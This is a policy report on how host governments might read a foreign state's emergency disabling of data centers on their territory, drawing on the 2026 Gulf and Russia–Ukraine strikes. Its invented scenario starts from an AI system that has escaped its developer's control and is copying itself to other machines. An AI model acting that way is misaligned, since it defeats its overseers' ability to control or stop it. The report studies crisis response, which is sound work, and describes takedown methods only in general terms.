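# How host states might perceive foreign disabling of their data centers

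## What a foreign takedown is and what the host state sees

An emergency takedown is the disabling of computers, remotely or physically, to stop an urgent danger such as an AI system out of control. When the computers are abroad, the takedown involves two states. The acting state carries out or orders the takedown, and the host state is the one where the data center is located, regardless of who owns it. The host state's leaders may know nothing about the danger. They may take the loss of the data center for sabotage or the start of a war, and respond accordingly.

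This report uses one invented example throughout. At three on a Sunday morning, state A disables a cluster of AI chips in state B by breaking into the building's cooling controls and letting the servers overheat. A's officials have concluded that an AI system on the cluster has escaped its developer's control and is copying itself to other machines, and they believe there is no time to ask B for help. B's duty engineer sees temperature alarms before the cluster shuts down. A hospital group's patient records, part of a bank's payment system and the payroll of B's defense ministry run in the same building, and they fail too. Nobody in B's government has heard of the AI system, and A has not yet said anything.

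### One building, many customers

Data centers are warehouse-like facilities that hold the equipment on which almost all digital activity relies, according to *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), written for members of the UK Parliament. It distinguishes enterprise data centers, which one organization runs for itself; co-location data centers, whose operators rent space to customers; hyperscale data centers, the huge sites of cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google; and AI data centers, specialized for the heavy computing that AI development needs. Each also has its own electricity supply, cooling, security and backup systems, which the UK government's policy paper *Data centres* (last updated in March 2026) counts as part of the data center.

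Customers share buildings to split the cost of power connections, chillers, generators and guards, which are expensive. Cloud providers also rent out slices of the same servers, so one machine may carry the workloads (computing jobs or services) of several organizations. In July 2022, two data centers serving one National Health Service trust broke down in a heatwave, and three hospitals lost most of their clinical IT systems, according to the same policy paper. In October 2026, a minister told Singapore's parliament that many services can fail at once when one data center fails, as Lee (2026) reported in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*.

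Data center tenants include governments, armed forces and intelligence services. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, covering work at every level of classification. Australia's government announced in July 2024 that Amazon would build a top-secret cloud for the country's defense and intelligence agencies in dedicated data centers. Routine government work is more likely to share data centers with other customers. A power surge in Singapore in February 2023 tripped the cooling at one data center and interrupted cloud services for government bodies and other customers, according to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), a release from the country's digital ministry.

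A state that disables a foreign data center has trouble knowing what else it will switch off. A hall used only to train AI models may hold no other customers' workloads, while an AI system on rented cloud capacity runs alongside many of them. Secret work may be in a separate building or behind a locked partition, and outsiders can seldom tell which. Outsiders can also claim that a site hosts secret work without proving it. After Iran's drone strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026, Iranian state media claimed that the Bahrain site had supported US military and intelligence operations. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) repeats the claim without confirming it.

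### Four ways to disable it

The mildest takedown is suspending an account. The cloud provider revokes a customer's access and stops that customer's machines. Other customers' machines keep running, and the provider can quickly reverse the suspension. If the provider is headquartered in the acting state, that state's government can order the suspension without touching anything on the host's soil. For example, Washington could order an American company to suspend an account at its facility in the Gulf. If the AI's developer is not local either, that facility is a third-country data center for Washington, meaning one in a state that is neither the acting state nor the home of the AI's developer or the data center's owner. However, suspension reaches only the accounts that the provider can identify, and a runaway system may have taken over other people's accounts.

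Remote interference does not need the provider's consent. The intruder can attack the servers, the network that connects them or, as A did, the building. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), an American law firm's advice to developers, lists cooling systems and building-management software among the likely targets. It also mentions a French case from October 2026, in which attackers took over the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of supermarkets and raised the temperature, forcing the shops to throw out stock. Overheating a server hall makes the machines shut down or break, whoever owns them. Such access usually takes preparation. Placing hidden access in another state's systems to disrupt them later is called prepositioning, and US agencies already warn that state-sponsored groups are doing it on American infrastructure networks. If B's investigators found A's way into the cooling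 controls, it would match what they would expect to find before a war. An intrusion made for defense looks the same as one made to prepare an attack, a problem known as the cybersecurity dilemma.

An acting state that wanted to cut the power to a good data center would have to stop its backups as well as its grid supply. Cutting only the grid connection would start the generators, and might also black out the surrounding district. In the industry's strictest class, every critical component has an independent backup and the site may be down for no more than 26 minutes a year, according to an August 2025 House of Commons Library briefing. Brookings names cooling systems, transformers and generators as the parts whose loss can take a large cluster offline.

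Physical destruction by missile, drone or explosive is the bluntest method, and nobody will mistake it for a technical fault for long. The March 2026 strikes caused structural damage, interrupted power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused more damage. Destruction stops whatever runs at the site for months rather than hours and can kill staff.

The redundancy that protects hospitals could also make any of these methods look more threatening to the host state. Operators can move workloads to another site when one fails, and an AI system with enough access might do the same. If A's officials feared that, they would want to disable several data centers at once, which is also how a competent attacker would begin an attack.

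### What official designation changes

Critical national infrastructure is the set of facilities that a government has formally listed as essential to the country's security, economy or public services. The UK added data centers to its list on 12 September 2024, the first addition in almost a decade, and the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals* put them on an equal footing with water and energy. The designation covers cloud operators as well as buildings. It brought a dedicated team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to security agencies and help in coordinating the emergency services. It also exempts the sites from planned emergency power cuts. The House of Commons Library pointed out that the designation by itself put no new duties on operators. Some sites holding sensitive data had already been given the status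 case by case, but it now applies to the whole sector, including a data center in England that trains AI models and serves no hospitals.

A separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, would introduce duties for data center operators. Ofcom, the communications regulator, would regulate most data centers of one megawatt or more, but those that serve only their owner would be covered only at ten megawatts or more. Operators would send a first notice within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre. The bill was still not law in late November 2026, and the House of Lords was due to return to it on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

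The deadlines closely match those of the EU's NIS2 directive, according to *The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, a guide by the British law firm TLT. NIS2, adopted in 2022, counts data center providers as digital infrastructure, one of its sectors of high criticality. Its Article 23 requires the operator's first warning to indicate, where applicable, whether the operator suspects a malicious act or cross-border effects. A European government might therefore have an operator's guess about the cause within a day, before anyone has done serious forensic work.

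American policy addresses data centers less directly. President Biden's April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure kept a list of sixteen sectors that includes information technology and communications but not data centers as a separate sector. The federal rules that WilmerHale describes for data centers concern foreign investment, foreign access to sensitive data and the export of advanced chips.

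Singapore's parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. It creates a license for "foundational digital infrastructure", which Lee reported that about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need. Licensees must report specified incidents to the regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which will share the information with the national Cyber Security Agency where the reporting rules overlap. The Parliament of Singapore's *Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) lets the minister choose when the law takes effect.

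These arrangements determine who is told first. At the outset, a civilian regulator would lead in Britain and a civilian ministry in Singapore, with a cybersecurity agency reading the same reports. Britain's agency is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence service, so specialists in intrusions by hostile states would be among the first to assess the outage. But the British bill exempts services that the intelligence agencies provide, and those that handle secret or top-secret data for the government. If a takedown disabled these along with civilian services such as hospitals, Ofcom might hear only about the civilian ones, while the agencies knew that more sensitive services had also failed.

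Leaders have so far made only modest commitments to defend data centers. In 2024, the UK government promised to step in after an attack on a data center holding critical patient data so that health services could continue, but it did not promise to retaliate. In November 2025, however, a minister told Parliament that the loss of data centers could have a "significant impact on national security, national defence or the functioning of the state" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). A government that has said this publicly will find it awkward to treat a foreign takedown as a commercial dispute.

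### Five readings in the first hours

It is five in the morning in state B, and officials have very little information. In a co-location building, the operator handles power and physical security while each customer manages its own machines, so no single party can describe the whole event. Even under the planned British rules, the notice due within 24 hours would contain only basic facts about the organization, the service and the incident. B's officials can read the outage as an accident, a crime, an emergency takedown, sabotage of B's AI program, or preparation for a first strike (an opening attack intended to cripple an opponent before it can respond).

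Past experience makes an accident the more likely explanation. In a 2023 survey by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, 60% of data center providers worldwide reported an outage in the previous three years, and about 14% of those outages were serious or severe. In October 2023, a cooling failure at a data center in Singapore disrupted major banks for more than 12 hours and caused 2.5 million payment and cash-machine transactions to fail. From the control room, that failure looked much as the attack on B would. But techUK, the British industry association, argues that the failure of one component very rarely takes out a whole site. The total loss of one site would therefore be a little suspicious, and the total loss of two would be more so, although the 2022 heatwave did cause two sites to fail completely.

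Criminals would usually demand money. No demand has arrived, but they may take days to send one, and traces of an intruder in the building's control software are as consistent with a gang as with a government.

B has no direct evidence that this was an emergency takedown. Information about what the AI system was doing and why A thought hours mattered is held by the developer, A's government, and perhaps the cloud provider. If only the AI cluster had stopped while the hospital and the bank kept running, B might have inferred a narrow aim, but someone who wanted to set back B's AI program would have chosen the same machines.

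That makes sabotage easy to believe, especially if the cluster belongs to a national project or was near the end of a long training run. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) argues that data centers become strategic targets as AI becomes an instrument of national power, and that a rival may attack them through cyber operations or supply chains as well as with missiles. Its model is a qualitative diagram of causes and effects, with quantitative simulation left to later work. The model explains why B's officials would suspect a rival, but it doesn't estimate how often rivals attack data centers.

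To judge whether a first strike is coming, B's defense staff would look for other outages, troop movements and hidden access to the power grid or military networks. The payroll outage proves little, but it means the defense ministry is among the victims. Finding no further signs in these hours would give little reassurance, since reports from elsewhere may be late. Because missing a real first strike would be so damaging, B might raise its military readiness even while its own analysts still thought an accident more likely.

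The political climate affects how officials interpret a takedown. *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a House of Lords committee wrote that the British public lacked a full picture of Russian, Chinese and Iranian hostility short of war, including cyberattacks and violence by proxies. Officials who have read such warnings for years will start from a different guess than officials who have not. Attribution, which means working out who caused an incident and sometimes saying so publicly, may eventually lead B to A. Three of the five readings would still be possible, because they differ in what A intended, which server logs don't record.

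### The security dilemma, and the missing case

A foreign takedown can create what scholars of international relations call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened, and the other's response leaves both less safe. John Herz coined the term in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking has the advantage over defending and when states cannot tell each other's defensive measures from offensive ones. A foreign takedown plausibly meets both conditions. A acts to protect itself, and perhaps B as well, from a dangerous machine. B sees that A can break into its infrastructure and has chosen to do so, and may decide to acquire the same access to A's. A's officials may then discover B's intrusions and feel threatened in turn.

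As of early December 2026, no state is publicly known to have disabled a data center abroad to stop an AI system. How a host would react therefore has to be inferred from events that each resemble part of the problem. Wartime attacks on data centers show what owners and governments do when the machines stop, but the attackers were openly hostile from the start. Covert sabotage of nuclear programs is closer to a takedown in its secrecy, but the saboteurs did intend to set the programs back. Outages blamed on the wrong party are relevant to the first hours after a takedown, and the American operations against extremist servers in 2008 and 2016 are relevant to whether to warn the host beforehand. None of these events involved a danger on the host's own soil that could have threatened the host next.

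## Iran's strikes on American-owned data centers in the Gulf, 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at the Gulf states that host American forces. Early on 1 March, drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged shortly afterward, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The attacker, the hosts and the owner's home country were all different states, which could easily also be true of an emergency takedown.

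### Damage and recovery

Amazon's first public notices about Bahrain, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), described a fault. At 05:56 UTC on 2 March the company was investigating errors, and about an hour later it blamed "a localized power issue". It mentioned only power trouble for most of that day, then announced at 00:22 on 3 March, more than 18 hours after the first notice, that drones had damaged its sites in Bahrain and the UAE. In the UAE it had at first said that "objects" had struck a building and started a fire, according to Reuters' *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). Amazon's engineers may have known more than they published, but a foreign customer who read only the status page would have taken the Bahrain outage for an accident, even in the first days of a war.

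Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with separate power, placed far enough apart that one accident should not stop two zones. The UAE region has three zones, and the drones badly impaired two. Customers had trouble reaching rented servers, file storage and databases, and some services in the third zone were also disrupted because they depended on the other two. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explained that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. An acting state that disabled several data centers at once would defeat the same protection.

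At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months and had suspended billing in the region, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that the company's status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE. In mid-September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. By then, most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or surviving copies, according to an Amazon statement quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

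In early March, Amazon reported damage to one facility in Bahrain and told customers to use the region's other zones. But in September it said that the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Something else must have damaged the region after the first days of March, most likely a strike on 2 April.

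### Lists, claims and threats

In March, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which carried out the attacks, declared that organizations in the Middle East connected with 18 American technology companies were "legitimate targets". The 18 included Cisco, HP, Intel, Oracle and Microsoft, according to *中东战火波及AI基建 阿联酋据称拟重新规划数据中心版图* (2026) by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. On 2 April the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's cloud center in Bahrain, according to Xinhua's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026). Bahrain's Interior Ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility, according to UNN's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain*, while Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. The IRGC also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government quickly denied it.

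A ceasefire followed in April, but by July the two sides were fighting again. On 21 July the IRGC claimed that several cruise missiles had "destroyed" Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, which it had already claimed to have destroyed in April. Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, found no response from Bahrain, the United States or Amazon. BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* reports that the Bahrain region was already out of service and that Amazon's status page showed no new damage. Amazon confirmed the March strikes and Bahrain confirmed the April one, but the July strike may never have reached its target.

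The largest threatened site, Stargate UAE, is still under construction. It is a $30 billion computing cluster, the first phase of a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming it as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. The map was apparently right. In Reuters's *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), two people familiar with the project confirmed the site's previously undisclosed location near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

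According to the same six-source report, published on 11 September, the UAE will probably build a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground, instead of one campus of 10 square miles. The first phase is expected to go ahead with extra protection from air attack. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to approval. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, replied that work was progressing as planned and that the details remained under "continuous review".

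Iran renewed its threats in October. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, warned that Iran would hit American data centers and AI sites across the region if the United States attacked again, according to the Iranian state broadcast *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (Press TV, 12 October 2026). Later that month, two senior Iranian security officials described detailed plans to attack undersea communications cables in the Gulf, according to Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). Cutting the cables could isolate data centers without physically damaging them.

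Rezaei repeated the data center threat in a CNN interview reported on 30 November and promised an American economic crisis worse than that of 1929. TechSpot's *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad* (2026) dismissed that forecast but said that sustained attacks would probably hurt the region's economies. The six Gulf monarchies together have about 115 data centers.

### How the hosts, Washington and Tehran read the strikes

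Bahrain and the UAE treated the strikes as attacks on themselves. Bahrain drafted UN Security Council *Resolution 2817 (2026)* on behalf of the Gulf states and Jordan, and the Council adopted it on 11 March by 13 votes, with two abstentions. The resolution opens by addressing the missile and drone attacks "against their territories" and the hosts' sovereignty. The Council also deplored the targeting of civilian objects, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026). Iran's ambassador called the vote a "blatant misuse" of the UN, as The Times of Israel's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran.

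Data centers were a small part of that complaint. Iran had also hit airports, ports and residential areas in the UAE, and the Emirati government does not appear to have protested separately about Amazon's buildings. Bahrain's Interior Ministry was more specific in April, blaming "Iranian aggression" for a fire at a company's facility. Iran's attack was aimed at an American company but may have hit a Bahraini one. Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai* reported that Bahrain had confirmed a hit on Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications firm that works with AWS.

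The hosts also had a commercial reason to say little. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that the war was an "economic earthquake" for states that had long marketed themselves as safe havens. Dubai's denial about Oracle may have been true, but a government in its position would also be tempted to deny a real hit. In private, Emirati officials were planning to protect data centers much as they would military sites. They were considering installing air defense systems with interceptors and jamming equipment, and putting the most sensitive facilities, including those for military data, inside mountains.

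Washington's view of the strikes is harder to establish, because the United States was already at war with Iran and does not appear to have protested separately about the data centers. When President Trump promised in July to make Iran pay "many times over", he was referring to the deaths of three American soldiers. The US military had a direct interest in the servers. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* noted that the military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude on AWS, and did not disclose whether the March strikes had affected its operations. American analysts have since treated such sites as more important. Brookings counts planned AI clusters in the UAE and Saudi Arabia among America's strategic assets, and warns that dependence on overseas clusters could lead to new American commitments to defend them.

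Iran gave a different reason each time. In March, the state-controlled Fars agency claimed that the strike in Bahrain was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The IRGC called the April strike its "first action" against American and Israeli "espionage" firms and presented it as revenge for assassinations, which does not fit well with Fars's claim. In July, Iran said it was replying to an American attack on an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin. By November, Rezaei was describing the data centers as "the heart of the U.S. economy", a reason that did not require them to have a military role. Because the reasons changed while the targets stayed much the same, a host state would have grounds to wait and see whether an acting state's explanation for a takedown lasts.

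The Gulf case cannot show how a host would react to an emergency takedown in peacetime. Iran was openly at war, wanted to cause damage and publicly claimed the attacks. Missiles were landing elsewhere in the host countries, so the hosts did not have to wonder whether an outage was an accident or decide whether to believe that the attacker was protecting them. The United States was bombing Iran before the first data center was hit, so its later strikes are not evidence of how it would respond to an attack on a data center alone. The case is more informative about things that do not depend on the attacker's motive, such as how long repairs take and which governments have a stake in the building.

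### Four governments and one building

When Russia and Ukraine strike data centers on each other's territory, the host and the intended victim are the same state. A strike on a data center in a third country can give up to four governments a claim to injury: the host, whose territory was violated; the owner's home state, whose company was attacked; the customers' governments, which may have lost public services or the work of their own AI developers; and the government the attacker meant to hurt, if it is none of these. In the Gulf, the United States was both the owner's home state and the intended target.

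Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus with American companies. The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for access to Nvidia chips and other American technology. An attack on the campus would therefore affect Tahnoun both as an owner and as a leader of the host state, and would also damage the UAE's agreement with Washington.

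These governments would have different evidence. The host can send police and engineers into the building. The owner's government can ask the company for its logs, while a customer's government may know only that a service has stopped. Their options for responding also differ. The host and the owner's government may have forces in the area, as the UAE and the United States do, but most customers' governments could do little beyond protesting and moving their workloads.

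States might disagree about whether the site was a legitimate target. Balents (2026) argues in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that once a workload has military significance, sharing a building with it becomes a liability for commercial customers. Iran claimed that the Bahrain site had a military role. In July it also threatened facilities that neighboring countries had made available to American forces. On that view, a host that rents space to a foreign army has already taken sides. A hospital in another country that uses the same cloud region has no say in the arrangement and may not know that the army is there.

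### Data embassies

Some governments keep their own computing on foreign soil so that the state can still function if an attack or disaster destroys the servers at home. A data embassy is a secure data center in another country under an agreement that gives the host state little or no jurisdiction over the data inside, according to IMPRI's *The future of Statehood in Cyberspace*. Estonia pioneered the idea after cyberattacks in 2007 and established its first data embassy in Luxembourg in 2019. Luxembourg and Bahrain both have policies for hosting data embassies, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *How data embassies can promote data security for all*.

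Disabling a data center that houses a data embassy would also offend the government whose data is stored there. Registries and identity systems are part of how a state operates, and their failure affects the government's credibility, as the Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) points out. While a company that loses a backup will claim on its insurance, a government that loses its backup land registry may feel that someone has attacked its embassy, even if the computers were in an ordinary rented room and the acting state did not know about them.

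The arrangement also makes it harder to know whom to contact. The host controls the power supply and the fire service but may have no right to inspect the servers, while the guest state has that right but no staff nearby. This matters more if data embassies begin to run AI. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) offers a framework for "digital embassies" that would give countries access to AI computing beyond their borders. If an AI system escaped control inside one, the host could truthfully say that it knew nothing about the system and had no authority to go in and stop it.

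It is uncertain how much protection the "data embassy" label would give. Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, doubts that "embassy" is the right word and suggests older terms such as "diplomatic enclave", according to Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* (2026). The critical essay *Data embassies* objects that Saudi Arabia's planned ones would run on American chips, cloud platforms and software. An American company could therefore still switch off the machines, even though the guest state would have immunity from Saudi courts. Legal immunity also does not protect a data center from drones. Amazon could not restore an entire cloud region in Bahrain, one of the few states with a policy for hosting data embassies.

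### A remote takedown in the Gulf

Suppose that state A, from the example at the start, faces the same emergency, but the cluster is in the UAE. An American cloud company owns it, and an Indian developer has rented most of it to run an AI system. Kenya keeps a backup of its land registry in the same building under a data embassy agreement. (These arrangements are invented.) A again breaks into the cooling controls, and the servers overheat and shut down. Nothing explodes, and A has told nobody.

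| Government | Connection | What it has lost | How it might read the takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Host | Services for local customers, and some of its reputation as a safe location | A fault, or an attack on its territory |
| United States | Home of the owner | An American company's equipment, and perhaps military workloads | An Iranian attack |
| India | Home of the AI's developer | The AI system and its unsaved work | Sabotage of its AI industry |
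| Kenya | Guest with a data embassy | A backup of a state registry | An attack on the Kenyan state |

The American interpretation is the most dangerous, because the United States might blame Iran. Rezaei has publicly threatened this kind of target, and France has blamed Iran for the October attacks on supermarket refrigeration, according to a headline in TechSpot. Overheating a server hall would look similar to those attacks. American officials might raise the readiness of their forces in the Gulf within hours, and Iran, which had done nothing, would see this. Meanwhile, the UAE might announce a technical fault to reassure investors. If A then explained what it had done, it would embarrass the UAE, the government it most needed to calm.

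A might call Abu Dhabi first because the data center is there, but that would inform only one of the four governments. Washington would still suspect Iran until A or the Emiratis told it otherwise. India would want to know why a foreign state had destroyed its developer's work without asking the developer to stop the system, and the Emiratis could not answer. The American operations against extremist servers in allied countries raised a simpler version of this problem because there were fewer governments to tell.

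The reactions would be different if A were the United States, which could order the company to suspend the developer's account. Investigators would find no intruder, and no American official would suspect Iran. But Abu Dhabi and New Delhi would learn that Washington could turn off computers they relied on.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale in June 2026. By Balents' account, Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its most capable models, which briefly took them offline worldwide. European officials read the order as a warning about who controls the AI they depend on, and some demand reportedly moved to Chinese open-source models. The UAE and India would be more likely to respond to an American shutdown by changing suppliers than by using force. For the UAE, that could mean restoring the AI ties with China that it gave up for American chips.

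## Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers, 2026

Russia and Ukraine began striking each other's data centers in the autumn of 2026, four and a half years into their full-scale war. Unlike Iran in the Gulf, each attacked sites in the enemy's own country, and within a few weeks both governments had spoken publicly as attacker and as victim.

### Russian strikes from mid-September

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications sites in mid-September, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group cited in NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026). On 23 September an attack on Kyiv damaged data centers housing two internet providers' equipment, and about 100,000 households had trouble getting online. The following night Russia destroyed a data center used by the hosting company MiroHost.

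Several of the sites were inside ordinary office buildings. On 25 September, Russia hit one in Kyiv that housed a data center of the telecommunications company Datagroup, which kept its services running from backup sites. A day later, a strike on another office building forced a Cosmonova data center to shut down and interrupted several television channels, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a 'mandatory digital detox'* (2026). The 25 September attack on Kyiv killed at least three people and injured seven, including a child, according to TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026), though the victims were not necessarily in a data center.

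Russia continued to strike Ukrainian data centers through October. *Russian Armed Forces Hit 5 Ukrainian Data Centers* (2026), a count by the Russian state news agency Sputnik based on defense ministry reports, lists six strikes that month on five data centers in and around Kyiv, Odesa and Mykolaiv. The ministry reported striking one of them, a facility of the bank UkrSibbank, twice.

### Ukrainian strikes in October

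Ukraine first hit back on the night of 7 to 8 October, when its drones set fire to a Yandex data center in the town of Sasovo. Yandex is Russia's largest technology company and runs a search engine, a taxi service and a large cloud business. The Moscow Times' *Ukrainian Drones Hit Yandex Data Center After Wave of Russian Attacks* (2026) called the attack the first confirmed strike on Russian data infrastructure since the 2022 invasion. Four more strikes followed in ten days, according to the dates in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

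| Date in October | Site | Company | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire and complete shutdown |
| 9 | Kaluga region | Yandex | Several modules disabled |
| 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown |
| 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank | Services normal, according to the bank |
| 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | Few details from the company |

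The strikes may have continued after that. In *Восстановление после атак*, a Russian article of 24 November, Ветохин (2026) wrote of mass attacks on data centers in October and November.

Yandex had rehearsed the loss of one of its six Russian data centers, but lost all or part of three in four days. It told cloud customers to consider recovery plans that didn't rely only on switching between parts of its infrastructure, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Amazon's customers in the UAE had faced the same problem in March. Yandex also changed its terms of service to exclude liability for failures caused by drone strikes.

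### What failed and what came back

After the first strike, users reported trouble with services run by Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon, T-Bank and the classified-advertising site Avito, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'* (2026). As more sites went down, people had difficulty using email, booking taxis, ordering food and paying through Yandex. The company's voice assistant stopped working in some households. Commercial courts reportedly canceled or postponed hearings. Yandex's cloud had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026, and the company did not disclose how many were affected.

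Yandex also sells services in neighboring countries such as Kazakhstan, but Antoniuk and ABC News describe failures only in Russia. Of the affected services they list, the closest to a foreign one is the Russian segment of TikTok. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, which would have been felt abroad, but the Council on Foreign Relations noted that others soon disputed this.

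Most experts consulted by the Associated Press expected repairs to take months or years, but much of the customers' data returned sooner. By 10 November, Yandex had restored access to 97.16% of the customer data in its cloud, according to Ананьева (2026), in *"Яндекс" сообщил о потере 2,84% данных Yandex Cloud из-за атаки на дата-центры*. The company said it could not recover the other 2.84% because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had kept no backups on the platform. By early December, it had recovered 99.99% of the data in Yandex Disk, its file storage service, according to Ведомости's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Computing capacity, which these figures don't cover, may take far longer to replace. After a takedown, state B could likewise recover its hospital records within weeks but still lack its AI cluster.

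Ukraine was better prepared in that it had stored critical data on servers in allied European countries, while Russia's digital sovereignty rules require data to stay in the country. Ukraine's internet is also spread across thousands of providers, so losing any one site did limited harm.

### The supercomputers

Yandex had three supercomputers for training AI models, two at Sasovo and one at Vladimir. In mid-October neither Yandex nor Sberbank had said whether the strikes had damaged any supercomputers, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*. Yandex's machines use American Nvidia A100 chips, launched in 2020, and sanctions would make replacements slow and expensive to obtain. Mikhail Klimarev, a Russian internet activist, told the Associated Press that the strikes had set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council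 on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI but to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already far from the cutting edge.

Reuters wrote that the strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, although Ukrainian officials had given a different reason. The choice of sites offers some support for Reuters's account. The strikes hit both of the sites with supercomputers, which an attacker picking three of the six data centers at random would do one time in five. The Sberbank site strengthens the case slightly, since a Russian state agency had reported in 2024 that it would house the country's biggest supercomputer. VKontakte's data center fits this account less well. Ukraine may instead have chosen large sites belonging to well-known companies, which in Russia are also the companies that develop AI.

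Officials in state B could suspect an attack on their AI program in the same way, even though the hospital and the bank lost their systems too.

### What each government said

Russia gave military reasons for its strikes. Its defense ministry said on 26 September that the data centers "process and transmit intelligence data for the Ukrainian Armed Forces". A day later it justified strikes on sites of Omega Telecom and the mobile operator Kyivstar by saying that they supplied fast internet to Ukrainian troops, who would now undergo a "digital detox" (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). The ministry also posted a picture of a drone with the words "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!", a joke that suggests it had little interest in persuading anyone abroad.

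Ukraine described its strikes as a reply. "We hit back," Zelensky told journalists on 8 October, after saying that Russia had been attacking Ukrainian data centers and was still doing so. In November a Ukrainian government communications center called the October operation a "mirror" response to the Russian attacks, according to LB.ua's *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (2026). For the Kaluga strike, Fire Point, the company that makes the drones, announced the hit on the data center, while the General Staff's statement, as summarized in Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026), listed rocket and missile facilities. Ukraine doesn't appear to have claimed that Yandex's sites had a military role.

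When its own data centers were struck, Ukraine reported harm to civilians and denied military losses. Its digital ministry put the number of affected households at 100,000. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no evidence of damage to military communications or government networks. Zelensky announced extra protection for data centers and said officials would be personally responsible for providing it. Prime Minister Serhiy Koretskyi described the danger as wider than data centers, saying, "All infrastructure is at risk."

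On 13 October, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov confirmed that Yandex was restoring its services after the attacks but said it was too early to discuss financial losses, according to Коммерсантъ's *Песков назвал преждевременным разговор о финансовых потерях «Яндекса» после атак* (2026). The next day, President Vladimir Putin held an unscheduled meeting on information security with Sberbank's chief executive among those present. The Kremlin said the meeting had nothing to do with the strikes. Maksut Shadayev, the digital development minister, called the attack on Yandex "unprecedented" and said his ministry was discussing protection with the military.

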